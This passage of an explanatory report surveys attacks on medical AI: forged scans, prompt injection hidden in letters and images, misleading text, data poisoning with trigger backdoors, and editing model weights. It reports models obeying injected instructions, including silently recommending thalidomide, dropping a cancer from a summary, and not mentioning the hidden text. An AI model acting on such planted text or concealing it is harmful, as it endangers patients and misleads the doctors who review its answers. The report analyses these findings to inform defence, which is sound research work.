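The team then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. The warning cut the attack's success rate from 99% to 70% for added tumours, but only from 96% to 90% for removed ones. (The paper's introduction gives lower rates for the warned radiologists, 60% and 87%.) Removals are harder to notice when the gap looks like normal lung. The radiologists recognised only 2 of the 30 removals they judged, and they suspected a removal at 5 of 23 unaltered places.

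These rates are rough because they come from three readers and 20 scans. Unless it was the patient's first scan, a radiologist in a hospital might also have last year's scan to compare, and would question why a nodule had vanished without treatment.

The realism of the forgery mattered. As a check, the team automatically pasted images of real tumours into healthy scans and asked one radiologist to tell them apart from scans with real cancer. The radiologist recognised all ten forgeries because the pasted tumours cut across airways or had a different grain from the surrounding lung, but also called three of the ten genuine scans fake.

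### Forged mammograms

Zhou and colleagues did a similar study on mammograms from Pittsburgh. They trained a model to detect breast cancer, then used GANs to insert cancerous tissue into normal images and remove it from images with cancer. They counted an attack only if the model had classified the original image correctly.

By that measure, the forgeries fooled the model in 251 of 363 cases (69.1%). Removing cancer worked in 42 of 44 cases (95.5%), while adding it worked in 209 of 319 (65.5%). But the model was mediocre and had detected only 44 of the 74 genuine cancers. A cancer whose score barely exceeds the detection threshold needs little editing to fall below it, so a better model might have been harder to fool.

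Five breast radiologists then judged 436 images as real or forged, without having to make a diagnosis. Half the images were forged. For training, they looked at 100 originals beside their forgeries, with a third image highlighting the differences. They then judged 440 new images. The table gives the share they judged correctly before and after training.

| Experience | Forged, before | Forged, after | Genuine, before | Genuine, after |
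|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Training clearly helped only the radiologist with 12 years of experience. The one with 13 years caught more forgeries afterwards but also doubted more genuine images, and the least experienced one became worse at recognising forgeries. Zhou and colleagues still think better training could help, since in theirs the radiologists only looked at examples, without any explanation.

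Even the best of these results would be hard to use in a clinic, where far fewer than half of all images would be forged. Suppose 10 of 10,000 mammograms were forged. A radiologist who recognised 71% of forgeries and 94% of genuine images would catch about 7 of the 10 and wrongly suspect about 600 others. With so many false alarms, a department would soon stop investigating every suspicion. The images in the study also had a lower resolution than real mammograms, and nobody knows whether full resolution would make forgeries easier or harder to recognise.

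### X-rays of nobody

Making the CT-GAN and Pittsburgh forgeries required people who could train neural networks, but by 2025 anyone could ask ChatGPT for an X-ray. In a study published in *Radiology* in March 2026, Tordjman and colleagues tested whether radiologists can recognise such images. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026), which publishes the journal, 17 radiologists from six countries looked at 264 X-rays, half real and half synthetic, in two sets. One set mixed real X-rays of various body parts with images from ChatGPT. The other mixed real chest X-rays with synthetic ones made by RoentGen, an open-source model from Stanford.

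The radiologists first saw the ChatGPT set without knowing what the study was about. When the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, 41% said that some images were AI-generated. This figure appears to be a share of the radiologists, since 7 of 17 is 41%, and Blum (2026) interprets it that way in *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists*. It is not the share of fake images they detected.

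Once the radiologists knew that some images were synthetic, they classified 75% of the set correctly on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Individual results ranged from 58% to 92% on this set and from 62% to 78% on the RoentGen set. Years of experience made no difference, although specialists in bones and joints did better than other radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* reports a similar figure from a separate study by Cronshaw and Williams, who used a different image generator.

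Blum adds that 76% of the 17 radiologists had not known that tools like ChatGPT could make realistic X-rays. They may therefore have failed to notice the fakes unprompted partly because they weren't suspicious, rather than because there were no visible clues. Tordjman describes the clues as bones that are too smooth, spines that are too straight and lungs that are too symmetrical. A later image generator could easily correct these faults.

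AI models were not reliable detectors either. On the ChatGPT set, GPT-4o, which had produced the fakes, classified 85% of the images correctly, GPT-5 83%, Llama 4 Maverick 59% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%, according to JUCM, a journal for urgent care clinicians. The radiologists' diagnoses were about 92% accurate on both real and synthetic images, so the fakes showed the intended injury or disease clearly enough for a specialist to diagnose it.

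RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* notes that the editorial accompanying the study is titled "The Democratization of Deceit". But a wholly synthetic X-ray is less useful for deception than an altered one. It does not show any particular person's anatomy, so, like a scan swapped in from another person, it would not match the patient's earlier images. Tordjman's example of misuse is a lawsuit over an invented fracture.

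### Between the scanner and the radiologist

To alter a patient's real scan, an attacker has to reach the file after the scanner creates it and before the radiologist reads it. In 2019 this could be easy. With permission from a hospital's management, Mirsky and colleagues covertly tested its radiology network. They intercepted and altered CT scans of a dummy on their way from the scanner to the archive. The scanner sent its images over the network twice, once without encryption and once over a connection that was supposed to be encrypted but carried readable data. The team also collected the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members within ten minutes.

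The hospital's PACS software had more than 2,000 installations worldwide. Its supplier told the team that customers did not encrypt this traffic because "it is not common practice". Some hospitals had old scanners or databases that could not handle encryption. Others assumed they did not need it because their PACS was not directly connected to the internet, but an attacker can still reach the traffic by plugging a device into the hospital's network or infecting a computer that can reach both the PACS and the internet.

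In a quick search, Mirsky and colleagues found 1,849 DICOM servers and 842 PACS servers exposed to the internet. A patient may also bring a scan on a disc from another hospital, in which case an attacker does not have to break in anywhere.

Scans are vulnerable partly because hospitals' security rules have mostly focused on keeping outsiders from reading them, rather than from altering them. The DICOM format has long allowed scanners to attach a digital signature that no longer matches if anyone alters the image, but the team had never seen a hospital use one. These findings are all from 2019, and hospitals may have improved their networks since.

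### Whether an attacker would bother

Forging a tumour seems an unnecessarily difficult way to do harm. Someone who can rewrite a scan in a hospital's archive could also delete it, swap two patients' names, change a drug order, or lock the whole system and demand a ransom.

This objection is largely right for an attacker who only wants to cause harm or disruption. Changing a few words in the radiologist's report would mislead an oncologist just as well and would not require a neural network. The main advantage of altering the scan is that it is harder to detect. Staff notice a missing scan and repeat it, and another doctor who opens the images may spot a false report. If the scan itself is false, the radiologist writes the wrong report in good faith and the whole record is consistent. An erased tumour could then go unnoticed until the patient has symptoms or another scan.

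An added tumour is easier to expose than a removed one, because a biopsy would find no tumour. But some attackers would have achieved their aim by then. In one scenario from Mirsky and colleagues, a political candidate withdraws from an election after a scan appears to show cancer.

CT-GAN's ability to alter many scans is a weaker reason for concern, because an attacker who wanted to stay hidden could alter no more than a few. CT-GAN works in milliseconds and needs no human editor, so malicious software could use it to alter many scans before anyone reads them. But the more scans it altered, the sooner doctors would notice a run of biopsies without cancer or of patients whose disease did not match their images.

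The objection fails most clearly for fraud, because the person committing it may be authorized to handle the image. Finlayson and colleagues mention a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. They imagine an insurer that guards against such fraud by having a model confirm from a photograph that each operation is needed. Deleting photographs or crashing the insurer's computers would not get a dishonest doctor paid. The doctor would need images that the model classifies as cancer but that look normal to a human auditor, and could produce them by making invisible changes to photographs of doubtful moles. This scheme depends on insurers letting a model decide with little human review, which was a prediction when Finlayson and colleagues wrote.

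According to Cosmos, the researchers who published in *Science* knew of no actual attacks in health care in 2019. The Berkman Klein Center (2019), a Harvard research centre whose staff co-wrote the *Science* article, said that adversarial examples had not yet had a significant impact outside research. RSNA's account of the 2026 study describes fraud and tampering as risks but mentions no real case. The lack of reported cases is some evidence that criminals still find other methods easier, but only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a hospital without a signed original for comparison could not reliably tell a well-made forgery from a genuine scan.

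## How misleading text changes a treatment recommendation

A single sentence in a document can be enough to mislead a treatment model that reads it, whereas forging a convincing CT scan takes a trained neural network and access to the file. For example, the 66-year-old woman with lung cancer and weak kidneys might bring her oncologist a letter from another clinic. If the letter contains a hidden instruction to recommend a particular drug, known as a prompt injection, the model may follow it. If the letter instead falsely claims that her kidneys have recovered, the model may drop its warning about the drug they would not tolerate. A filter that looks for instructions would let the false claim through because it contains none.

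### Why a model can follow a document

An ordinary program keeps its instructions apart from its data. A hospital database can store the surname "Delete" without deleting anything, because the program treats whatever is in the surname field as a name. An LLM, however, receives instructions, questions and documents as one sequence of text. Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *What the model knows but does not say* that it therefore has no formal way to tell instructions from data.

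Developers use special markers, called control tokens, to show where one part of the input ends and the next begins, and training teaches the model to prioritize the developer's instructions. But this is only a learned tendency, which can fail, and the markers are part of the same sequence as the rest of the input.

Hauke and colleagues took 50 hospital discharge letters, hid an instruction in each to recommend the blood pressure drug nifedipine, and gave them to Gemma 3, an open model from Google. The model did not recommend nifedipine for any of the unaltered letters. When the instruction looked like a hospital's own prescribing note, the model recommended nifedipine in 35 of 50 answers, and 30 answers cited the note as a reason. When the team delivered the instruction with control tokens, the model recommended nifedipine in all 50 answers and never mentioned an instruction. Nifedipine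 is a common drug, and the model often listed it among similar ones, so its recommendations read like ordinary advice.

Software can strip control tokens from a letter before the model reads it. Ordinary sentences are harder to filter because a treatment model has to rely on the information in documents. For example, a letter from another clinic may be the only record of an allergy or an earlier diagnosis.

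### Where outside text enters

Goh and colleagues distinguish direct injection, in which the user types the instruction, from indirect injection, in which the instruction arrives in material from elsewhere. A treatment model can receive outside text by at least five routes:

| Route | Who could write or change the text |
|---|---|
| Patient's message | The patient, or someone using the patient's account |
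| Referral letter or imported note | The other clinic, or anyone who handles the document on the way |
| Retrieved web page or guideline | The publisher, or someone who has tampered with the page |
| Browser extension | The extension's maker, who can change a question after the user has typed it |
| Words inside an image | The outside imaging centre, or anyone who handles the file |

The misleading text may be invisible to people. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) mentions zero-width characters, white space and file metadata as ways to hide it. An attacker who can retrain the model doesn't need hidden text, because fine-tuning attacks change the model itself. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* covers both these attacks and prompt attacks.

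False text can also enter a patient's record without an attacker. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) describes how doctors copy a mistaken diagnosis from one progress note to the next until it reads like confirmed history.

How an attack reaches the model can affect how much harm it does. In *MPIB*, Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) placed unsafe instructions either in the user's question or in retrieved documents, tested 13 open models, and rated the harm in each answer from 0 to 4. When the instruction was in a document, more of the harmful answers were moderate rather than severe. The overall rates of harm are less reliable, because another LLM rated the answers and only 72.8% of its ratings of attacked cases were in a usable format. The main results cautiously count the rest as harmful, which probably overstates the harm.

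### Simulated consultations

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (*JAMA Network Open*, December 2025), Lee, Jun and colleagues tested whether injected text could make commercial models recommend useless or dangerous treatments. Their 12 scenarios range from ginseng for diabetes to thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy.

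Each scenario is a conversation of six turns between a patient and a model. The patient describes a complaint, asks for treatment at turn 3, receives the main recommendation at turn 4, asks about safety and gets follow-up advice at turn 6. In the attacked conversations, a program added hidden text to the patient's request at turn 3. This text used details of the patient's condition to make an unsafe treatment seem suitable in the milder scenarios, and cited invented meta-analyses or guidelines in the most dangerous ones. An attack succeeded if the model recommended that treatment at turn 4.

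The team tested three small, inexpensive models and ran every scenario three times on each, with and without the attack. That makes 108 attacked conversations and 108 controls. These are the results for the attacked ones:

| Model | Unsafe advice at turn 4 | Unsafe advice at turn 6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 of 36 (100%) | 30 of 36 (83.3%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 (100%) | 31 of 36 (86.1%) |
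| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 (83.3%) | 14 of 36 (38.9%) |
| All three | 102 of 108 (94.4%) | 75 of 108 (69.4%) |

Only 4 of the 108 control conversations (3.7%) contained the unsafe advice at turn 4, although the article's breakdown by type of scenario shows just one. The attack still succeeded in 57 of 63 conversations (90%) after excluding the 45 that targeted ginseng, a herbal supplement about which bad advice may be easy to elicit.

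The 69.4% persistence rate needs more caution, because some of the apparent lasting effect would have occurred without the attack. In the opioid scenarios, the models gave the unsafe advice at turn 6 in 18 of 36 attacked conversations, but they also gave mildly inappropriate opioid advice in 10 of 36 controls.

The results by level of harm do not match the study's design. The study has three scenarios of moderate harm, four of high harm and five of extremely high harm, with nine attacked conversations per scenario. That makes 27, 36 and 45 conversations, respectively. But the article reports success in 42 of 45 conversations for high harm and 33 of 36 for extremely high harm, so the two groups are apparently swapped.

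The individual failures fit this explanation. All six came from Claude 3 Haiku. Three were in the thalidomide scenario, which is classed as extremely high harm, and three were in scenarios about oxycodone for coughs or flu-like illness, classed as high harm. The success rate for the most dangerous advice should therefore be 42 of 45, or 93.3%, instead of the 91.7% in the abstract. The difference is small, but later papers, including the one by Hauke and colleagues, have repeated the wrong figure.

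A more serious limit is that the attack requires a lot of access. The program rewrote the patient's own message, which a malicious browser extension could do, but such an extension could also rewrite the model's answer on the screen without misleading the model. The study is therefore better evidence of how models respond to hidden text than of how easily an attacker could deliver it. The simulated patients also received the advice directly, whereas a clinician would normally review it first, outside exceptions such as the Utah prescription pilot.

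In October 2025, Lee and colleagues tried a refined attack on three flagship models, using only the thalidomide scenario. This time, code in the browser added hidden instructions to the patient's first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended thalidomide in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four of five. None of the models recommended it without the attack.

Five runs per model give only a rough estimate of the attack's success rate. Five successes out of five are compatible with a true rate as low as 48%, and four out of five with one as low as 28%. The test shows that an attacker could get all three models to recommend thalidomide to a pregnant patient, but not that they are as vulnerable as the small models in other scenarios. Claude 3 Haiku had refused to recommend thalidomide in the main experiment, but the attack there was different, so the test does not show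 that Claude had become less safe.

### Words inside an image

An attacker can write words on a scan without the calculations that the attacks in the previous section require. Clusmann and colleagues tried this with images from 18 patients, all with a confirmed and clearly visible cancer. The images included liver scans, photographs of melanomas, endoscopy pictures and microscope slides.

The team asked four models from 2024 to describe each image, with and without an instruction to report the organ as healthy. They put the instruction in the question, in the image or in another image just before it. In some versions, the words in the image were tiny or almost as dark as the black background, so a person would probably overlook them. The team counted 594 attacks, and the rates below for answers given with the instruction come from 509 answers.

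| Model | Cancers missed without injection | Cancers missed with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Low-contrast words worked about as well as clear ones on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but less well on the two Claude models. Claude 3 Opus had a miss rate of 69% with clear words and 14% with low-contrast ones. The 14% is lower than its 35% miss rate with no injection, which shows how much chance can affect results from 18 patients. An instruction in the preceding image generally did less harm than one in the image itself.

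The team also tested three countermeasures: a reminder to follow high ethical standards, a second copy of the model that checked the first one's answer, and both together. Only the reminder helped, and only with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the share of successful attacks fell from 64.8% to 27.8%. The second copy received the same image, so the same text could mislead it too.

These are old models, and even without an attack they missed many obvious cancers, so no hospital should have used them for diagnosis. Every image in the study contained a cancer, so the study could not test whether injected words would make a model report cancer in a healthy patient.

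Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, tested false labels on surgical videos. A label saying there was no bleeding made all four models miss some real bleeding, and a label saying there was bleeding made them report some that was not there. Even when the label looked like ordinary information from the camera equipment, OpenAI's o4-mini-high recognised bleeding in only 50% of cases, compared with 80% without a label. Each of these comparisons used only ten clips.

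A false label can mislead a model even if it contains no instruction. The table shows the accuracy of five of the models that Guasch-Martí and colleagues tested with misleading information. The models classified images, and guessing would score about 42%. The last row shows a version of Aloe-Vision with extra training on misleading examples.

| Model | No false text | False caption on image | False caption in question | Wrong answer suggested |
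|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 70.2% | 6.4% | 10.9% | 38.5% |
| Lingshu-32B (medical) | 68.9% | 2.7% | 29.8% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 66.8% | 0.1% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Aloe-Vision-72B (medical) | 63.0% | 3.5% | 8.2% | 75.0% |
| Aloe-Vision-72B, extra training | 66.6% | 16.2% | 51.0% | 63.5% |

With a false caption on the image, every model scored far below the 42% or so expected from guessing. A model that was merely confused would have scored about as well as guessing, so these models must have been taking their answers from the caption. Text on real scans can be useful, such as a marker for left or right, but the models were wrong to follow the text even when the image contradicted it.

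The extra training used 17,200 misleading examples, all made from bone-fracture X-rays, but it also helped with other kinds of image. The retrained model was still wrong more than 80% of the time when the false caption was on the image. After retraining, its score with a suggested wrong answer fell from 75.0% to 63.5%. The original score was suspiciously high, because the model had done better with a wrong suggestion than without one. It may have been avoiding the suggested answer instead of using the image.

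### False statements and unreasonable requests

Training models to be helpful also makes them sycophantic, meaning they tend to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. In *When Helpfulness Backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this with 50 drugs that have both a brand name and a generic name. They asked each model to write a letter warning people about new side effects of one version and telling them to take the other. The request makes no sense because the two are the same drug, and the team's earlier work had shown that the models could match the brand and generic names.

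GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini nevertheless wrote the letter for all 50 drugs when the request gave the generic name as the replacement. The smaller of two Llama 3 models wrote it for 47 drugs and the larger one for 29. When the prompt allowed the models to refuse and reminded them of the need to recall information about the drugs, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused in 47 of 50 cases. Much of the problem was therefore that the models did not use information they could recall.

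The team also retrained GPT-4o-mini on 300 examples of good refusals. The retrained model refused all 100 similar requests about cancer drugs, up from 12 before retraining. But it carried out only 15 of 20 reasonable requests, such as letters about real drug recalls, so the training had made it somewhat too cautious.

In a hospital, a false claim is more likely to appear in the notes than in a strange request. Hauke and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models elaborated on invented clinical details in 50% to 82% of cases. The largest test of this kind, *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026), added one false but plausible sentence supporting a wrong answer to each of 10,932 medical questions, mostly from exams. Average accuracy across 11 model configurations fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. The models changed 51.5% of the answers they had originally got right, and 69.5% when the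 false sentence was attributed to an authority such as a guideline or a discharge note.

Some of those changes may have been reasonable. Clinicians and medical researchers checked whether the original answer was still correct after the addition in a sample of the questions, and about one in six failed, which is too few to explain the whole drop. A better objection is that everything in an exam question is supposed to be true, so a model that accepts an extra sentence is following the rules of exams. Patient records can contain false statements, but a model cannot tell from the question alone whether to read it as an exam question or as a patient record.

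True information helped a great deal in another version of the test, where Zhou and colleagues added a supporting sentence to every option, true for the correct answer and false for the others. Average accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as without any additions, though the models still changed 18.7% of their originally correct answers. A treatment model that retrieves a sound guideline alongside a misleading letter may therefore do much better than one that retrieves only the letter.

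Linzmayer and Elhadad used many of the same questions to test whether models are misled more by invented medical evidence for a wrong answer or by a bare assertion that the answer is correct. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong answer in 21% of cases after the invented evidence and in 49% after the bare assertion. The two open models in the study were also more likely to accept the assertion. An attacker may therefore not need any medical knowledge to mislead a model.

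The claimed source mattered even more. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong answer 71 percentage points more often when the assertion was attributed to an authority, 53 points more often when it had no particular source, and only 4 points more often when it came from the patient. If models treat real documents the same way, a false referral letter or guideline is far more dangerous than a false message from a patient, and models may also give too little weight to patients who are right.

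Misleading text can still change the recommendation when a system uses several models. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, studied systems in which several copies of a model play different specialists and discuss a case. In one example, a system correctly recommended a preventive drug for a newborn whose mother had HIV. After the researchers added one note claiming an expert consensus, the system recommended only reassurance.

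On US medical licensing exam questions, such additions changed 26.8% of correct answers to the attacker's choice in one of these systems, compared with 28.7% for a single copy of the same model. With a different model, the group did worse than the single copy, at 60.9% compared with 52.2%. Discussion helps when participants make different mistakes, but here they had all read the same false note.

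### What the doctor can notice

A doctor who reads only the model's answer may find no sign of the false text. In one subset of their questions, Linzmayer and Elhadad found that 87% of GPT-5.4's answers did not mention the bare assertion. Of the answers that did not mention it, 61% gave the wrong option. The two open models also show their reasoning, which mentioned the false text much more often. OpenAI does not release GPT-5.4's full reasoning, so a hospital using that model could not check its full reasoning for the false text.

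Omissions are especially hard to notice. In another experiment by Hauke and colleagues, hidden text instructed Gemma 3 to give a reassuring summary of a discharge letter and leave out the diseases. The model reported one patient's kidney cancer when it summarised the original letter, but not the altered one. Two physicians who judged a sample of the answers flagged almost none of those with omissions. A doctor who knew the patient would probably notice at once that the cancer was missing, but a doctor who relied on the summary for lack of time to read the letter would not.

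### Whether newer models resist better

The surgical study is one of the few to compare two generations of the same model. False text in the question reduced the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Pro from 74% to 26%, and that of its successor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 80% to 45%. The newer model occasionally warned that a label did not match the video. Sakib and colleagues tested models from two developers. The newer one, Qwen3.8, changed its answer about half as often as Llama 3.3, although it has fewer than half as many weights. Both comparisons suggest that newer models are harder to mislead, but the second may reflect differences between the developers.

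Models from 2026 are still often misled. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, a single false sentence made GPT-5.4 abandon 36.1% of its correct answers and Gemini 3.1 Pro 65.0%, even when they could reason before answering. Gemini had the highest accuracy of all the models on the original questions, at 83.5%, but it was also one of the easier models to mislead, and its accuracy fell to 29.9% with the false sentences.

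Resistance also depends on the kind of text. For one of the group systems, Sakib and colleagues found that existing defences could stop both attacks that gave the model an instruction. Against the note that claimed an expert consensus, the best existing defence still let through 31% of attacks with Qwen3.8 and 44% with Llama 3.3. The models had the medical knowledge to reject the false text. When the team returned to cases where an attack had worked and separately asked the same model whether the patient's findings supported the added text, the model rejected the text in 84% to 89% of them.

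## How corrupted training data changes a medical model

Unlike a false letter, which can mislead a treatment model about one patient, corrupted training data can mislead it about thousands, across all the hospitals that install it. Nothing in those patients' records will explain the error. An attacker can corrupt the web text from which an LLM first learns, the examples developers later use to adapt it to medicine, the labelled scans in a hospital's archive, or the updates hospitals exchange when they train a model together. Someone with access to the finished model can also edit its weights directly.

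Data poisoning is slow because it has no effect until someone trains a model on the data and puts it into use. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes prompt injection as often the more pressing risk for tools that retrieve documents or act on their own. But a poisoned model may pass every test a hospital runs before installing it.

### Backdoors and general damage

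Suppose a model finds 90% of lung nodules. If an attacker swaps many of its training labels at random, the retrained model might find only 75%, and a test on ordinary scans would show the drop.

A backdoor makes a model fail when its input contains a trigger. To create one, an attacker adds a small bright square, the trigger, to the corner of some training scans that contain nodules, and labels those scans "no nodule". The trained model still finds 90% of nodules on ordinary scans but misses nearly all of them when the square is present. A test set without the square cannot reveal this fault, however large the set is. Chest X-ray models have learned similar shortcuts by accident, from clues to the hospital where the image was taken.

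Poisoning can also change a model's advice on one subject without any trigger. A model might recommend one company's drug to every patient with high blood pressure and otherwise behave normally. Anyone who tests its blood pressure advice will find the fault, but a general medical exam may contain too few questions on the subject to reveal it.

### False medical text on the web

The neurosurgeon Eric Oermann warns in an article from NYU Langone, a New York hospital group, that LLMs rely heavily on unverified training data. To test the consequences, his team simulated an attack by planting false medical information in a popular training dataset, according to AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety site. The study, by Alber and colleagues, was published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025.

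*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results of an attack in which misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data, or one token (a word or part of a word) in 100,000. Harmful answers rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard benchmarks did not change. Artsi and colleagues call the attack low-cost but give no figure for the cost.

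A 4.8% rise is modest if it is relative, since 20 harmful answers in every 100 would become 21. If it means percentage points, 20 would become about 25. Either way, the benchmark result matters more to a hospital, because benchmark scores are often its only evidence about a model's medical knowledge.

Alber and colleagues also built a filter that checks medical statements against a knowledge graph, a database of established links such as which drug treats which disease. The filter caught 91.9% of the harmful content (its recall), and 81.3% of its flags were correct (its precision), so about one flag in five was a false alarm. The summary gives a combined F1 score of 85.7%, but these two figures give 86.3%. Precision depends on how common harmful answers are. If half of the tested answers were harmful, for example, the filter must have flagged about 21% of the sound ones. In a hospital where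 one answer in 100 was harmful, the same filter would raise more than 20 false alarms for every harmful answer it caught.

### A share of the data or a fixed number?

Researchers used to assume that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger datasets safer. In a dataset of 260 billion tokens, an attacker would need about 155,000 poisoned documents of 1,680 tokens each to reach 0.1%, a share used in earlier experiments.

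Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a language model write gibberish when its input contained a trigger. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens.

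The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for a model with 600 million weights and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to a task. The team taught Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the backdoor worked, even when the team used 100,000 clean examples instead of 1,000.

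The linear model from the earlier example of invisible image changes also suggests why clean data might offer so little protection. After each training example, the program adjusts the weight *wⱼ* of every feature *xⱼ*:

*wⱼ* ← *wⱼ* − *η*(*p* − *y*)*xⱼ*

Here *p* is the model's probability of a nodule, *y* is the label (1 for a nodule, 0 for none), *η* sets the size of the adjustment, and *xⱼ* is 1 if the bright square is present and 0 if it is not. Because *xⱼ* is 0 on a clean scan, training on clean scans leaves the weight for the square unchanged, and adding more of them would not undo what the model learned from the poisoned scans.

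Real networks share weights between features, so training on clean data can still weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text alone, the success rate of one of their backdoors slowly fell.

This reasoning applies only if the trigger is absent from the clean data. If an attacker mislabels ordinary nodules without adding a square, every correctly labelled nodule pushes the same weights in the opposite direction, so the share of bad scans should matter a great deal. 250 bad scans make up 2.5% of a set of 10,000 but only 0.025% of a set of 1,000,000. A backdoor with a rare trigger might work equally well in both sets, but an attack without a trigger that needed 2.5% would require 25,000 bad scans in the larger one.

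It is also easy to teach a model to produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues did not test whether more complicated behaviour needs more examples, or whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the safety training that commercial models later go through. They did not study medical models, and their largest model was small by commercial standards.

### Poisoned examples in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining, and a hospital or small company can do it. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* used 1,200 discharge notes from a Boston hospital, 1,000 for training and 200 for testing. GPT-4 wrote a normal and a harmful answer to each of three questions about every patient. The harmful answers advised against the COVID-19 vaccine, prescribed ibuprofen with warfarin (a combination that can cause serious bleeding), or ordered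 scans regardless of need.

The table shows how often five of the eight models gave each recommendation after training on normal answers and after training on harmful ones.

| Model | COVID-19 vaccine | Dangerous drug pair | Ultrasound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% → 20.4% | 0.5% → 60.2% | 49.5% → 97.0% |
| GPT-4 | 99.5% → 2.5% | 1.0% → 77.1% | 19.9% → 77.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% → 12.9% | 5.5% → 94.5% | 36.3% → 100% |
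| Llama 2 70B | 86.6% → 2.5% | 1.0% → 80.6% | 22.4% → 81.6% |
| PMC-Llama 13B (medical) | 88.6% → 2.5% | 1.5% → 74.1% | 23.9% → 84.6% |

The study also put the harmful instructions in the prompt instead of the training data, which worked about as well on most models. GPT-4 recommended the vaccine to 4.0% of patients, down from 100%. The attack worked much less well on PMC-Llama, which is bad at following instructions and prescribed the dangerous pair of drugs in only 11.4% of cases. Fine-tuning does not depend on how well a model follows instructions, so a model that resists prompt injection may still be easy to poison.

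These models gave harmful advice about patients in general, without a trigger, so they did not have a backdoor in the strict sense. A pharmacist who tried a few cases would probably notice the ibuprofen and warfarin. Benchmarks are less likely to expose the problem. The team tested GPT-4o on three sets of medical questions and concluded that poisoning hardly affected its scores. This is mostly right, but on one set the model trained against vaccines scored 69.9% while the clean model scored 73.6%, a larger gap than chance would usually produce. A hospital with only the poisoned model would have no reason to find 69.9% suspicious.

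The poisoned models also had somewhat larger weights, but a hospital would again need a clean version for comparison to use this as a warning sign. Asking GPT-4 to check the answers did not help either. Its reported accuracy at telling clean answers from malicious ones was below 1%. Guessing would score about 50%, so this presumably means GPT-4 recognised almost none of the malicious answers.

Harmful recommendations became more common as the team replaced more of the normal answers with harmful ones. For CT scans and X-rays, the effect levelled off when about 75% of the answers were harmful. The training set always contained 1,000 notes, so 75% was also 750 examples, and the experiment cannot show whether the effect depends on the share of harmful examples or their number. The results suggest that hundreds of harmful examples may be necessary to change a model's advice for all patients.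 In Souly and colleagues' experiments, no clean answer contradicted the trigger in the way that normal vaccine advice contradicts harmful vaccine advice.

### Editing the weights directly

An attacker who has a model's weights can insert false facts without poisoning any data. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) did this in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* by changing about 1.1% of the weights, all in one layer. In a model with 7 billion weights, that would be about 77 million weights.

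Their method treats the layer as a store of associations. A list of numbers *k* represents a subject such as insulin, and the layer, a table of weights *W*, turns it into another list, *v* = *Wk*, which leads the model to say that insulin treats high blood sugar. The attacker first searches for a list *v*\* that would make it say "low blood sugar" instead, advice that could kill a patient. In simplified form, the edit is then:

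*W′* = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*)

Multiplying *W′* by *k* gives *v*\*. For an input that has nothing in common with *k*, the added term is zero and the layer's output stays the same. Such an edit can therefore change one fact and leave the rest of the model's knowledge nearly intact.

Han and colleagues tested edits that inserted 1,025 false biomedical statements into language models. The edited models usually preferred the false completion, even when the team reworded the question, and the models still predicted general text as well as before. The edits also worked more reliably than fine-tuning on the same statements. In a separate test on Llama 3 8B, false statements related to medical licensing questions changed 36.0% of its answers. That figure includes every changed answer, whether or not the new answer was wrong.

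The evidence that the false facts persist is weaker. The team inserted a false fact, asked unrelated questions and then returned to the subject, and the model still gave the false answer. But this was expected, because a model's weights do not change during a conversation. A better test would be to retrain the edited model on clean medical data, as a hospital might after downloading the model.

All of these models are old by now. The route is still open wherever hospitals download models from public repositories.

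### Labels in an imaging archive

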